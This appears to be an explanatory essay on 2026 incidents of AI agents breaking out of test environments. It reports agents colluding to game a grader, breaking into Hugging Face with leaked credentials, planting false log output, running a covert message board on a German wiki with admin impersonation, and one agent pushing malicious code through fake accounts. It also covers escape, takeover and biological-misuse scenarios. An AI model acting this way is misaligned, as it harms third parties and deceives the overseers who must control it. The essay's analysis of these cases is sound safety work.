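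Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. All the agents could install software from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave messages for one another there. An agent posted the first message on the main board on July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were taking part.

According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents took less than four hours to find a method that produced the correct answer to any task. But they expected an automatic grader to check how they had obtained the answer, and they spent days looking for ways to fool it, although OpenAI had apparently not set up any such check.

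The agents organized this work themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would give the others information about the grader. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

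On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* said the aim was to steal the test's answers, but METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the grader worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

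A goal spread through the message board somewhat like an infection, as one agent after another read the messages, adopted it and recruited others. But OpenAI had launched these agents, including the later batches that joined, so the group grew by recruitment, not replication. Activity fell sharply after many of the runs ended on July 12, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, but the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. Changes to a popular model could have done much more harm, because people download models and run them on their own computers. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies in a similar way, through accounting software they trusted.

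The attack also shows that logs can be unreliable. At least 96 of the agents' records, about 7 percent, contained false output that the agents had planted by disguising one command as another. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the grader. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes, and it did not investigate the extent of the security breach.

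### Messages on a German wiki

An earlier episode came to light in September, when Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a publicly editable German-language site for programmers. From May 2026 the agents used the site as a message board, sharing ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages and told one another where to find them.

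Two outside researchers found the edits while searching the internet for unauthorized activity by AI agents. They linked the agents to OpenAI on good circumstantial evidence. About half the agents had chosen names that suggested the company, much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. OpenAI said it could not comment on a report it had not seen, but it disputed one expert's view that the agents' tampering with the site was attempted hacking.

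In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reported that independent researchers had found other sites besides the wiki where agents, apparently also OpenAI's, posted messages and shared data without authorization.

The agents on the wiki also impersonated an administrator. They created an account with almost the same name, replacing one letter with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical, according to the researchers quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

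A more serious deception occurred in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project. The agent studied the project's maintainers, created fake accounts and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When a bystander objected, it denied the accusation and edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The institute said no harm resulted.

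### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

People have used the word "escape" for all of these events. Sourbut (2026) distinguishes several meanings in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. An agent breaks in when it enters a system without permission, and breaks out when it leaves the environment meant to contain it. It would fully escape if it kept running where its developer could no longer stop it. Sourbut writes that breaking in and breaking out have happened, while full escape is still hypothetical.

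The Hugging Face agents did both. They got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, and they entered another company's servers. The wiki case is less clear. Anyone could edit the site, so most of the agents' messages required no break-in, and if these agents had permission to use the web, they did not break out either. But they were using the internet in ways that OpenAI presumably had not intended.

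The most important distinction for a digital pandemic is between breaking out and full escape. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can stop all the agents that use it by ending their runs. After a full escape, defenders would have to find the copies one by one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a similar distinction by the writer Samuel Hammond, who reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that has left its servers and is acting to evade human control.

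Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. He warned of a botnet, a network of infected machines under common control, that could cause billions of dollars in damage, or more if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards.

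Damage of that size would be similar to NotPetya's and far below COVID-19's. Criminals have run botnets for more than twenty years, which supports the view in Bonifacic (2026), *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that the threat is less novel than it seems. But a botnet that keeps planning after its creator has lost control of it would be new.

### The argument over the word "rogue"

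Many critics think "rogue" is the wrong word because it suggests that the agents rebelled. Techdirt calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents did what they were trained to do and that the security around them was "extremely lax". Fortune (2026) quotes a similar objection, that agents in an incident at Anthropic were only following human instructions. On this view, the blame lies with the companies that built and tested the agents.

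In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defended a narrower use of the word. He agreed that the model had not developed malicious goals of its own, but argued that its behavior went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

The critics are right that there is no good evidence of an independent agenda. The Hugging Face agents were still trying to pass a test. But nobody told them to attack a company, and they recognized in their reasoning that they shouldn't. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports similar behavior when the AI Security Institute replayed its test. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked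 separately.

A virus has no goals, and an agent doesn't need malicious ones to be dangerous. An agent that copied itself to finish an ordinary task could be as hard to remove as one that copied itself to survive. Motive would matter more to whether agents caused mass death. Agents trying to pass a test have little reason to shut down a power grid and keep it down for months, but a person who wanted to kill many people could instruct agents to try.

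### From software to a real pathogen

Such a person, or an agent without human control, might also use software to help cause a biological pandemic. Deaths from a purely digital pandemic depend mainly on how long computers stay down, but once a contagious pathogen is spreading, people infect one another whether or not the computers work. If the pathogen were as deadly as the 1918 influenza, it could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people even if defenders had already removed every copy of the software.

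A laboratory accident or a vaccine trial probably started the 1977 influenza pandemic. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and it would have changed far more if it had been circulating among people since then.

Software can't cause a biological pandemic alone. It can search the literature, give advice, write messages and send payments. But today it needs people, or laboratory machines that people supply and maintain, to obtain biological materials, work with them safely, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and release the result. An agent would have to persuade, pay or deceive these people, any of whom might become suspicious. Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse dangerous requests, and many check orders for this reason, though not all countries require it.

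Money and education have not been enough to overcome these obstacles. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had large funds and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its repeated attempts to use biological weapons killed nobody, as far as is known. Its attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a dozen people. Better advice might have helped the cult's biological weapons work, so it matters how much AI helps with practical tasks.

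Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. Of these, 77 could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

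The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people in either group finished that the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

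The result also doesn't apply directly to newer models. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and AI models have improved greatly since then in fields where researchers have tested them repeatedly. In computer security, for example, models went within months from rarely producing a working exploit to doing so routinely. Their help with laboratory work may improve more slowly, because a model can't feel how firmly someone is holding a pipette, but only a new trial could measure the improvement. A trial with beginners is also weak evidence about an agent that hires a trained biologist, who would need much less help.

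Software could also make an existing pandemic worse. In May 2021, during COVID-19, ransomware forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computers nationwide, and full recovery took months. In a study of American hospitals, ransomware raised in-hospital deaths by 21 percent at the hospitals it hit. If a worm did the same everywhere throughout a pandemic in which 10 million people would otherwise have died in hospital, it would add about 2 million deaths. This estimate assumes an outage far longer than those in the study. But the attack would require no laboratory work, and an agent that could plan could wait until hospitals were full.
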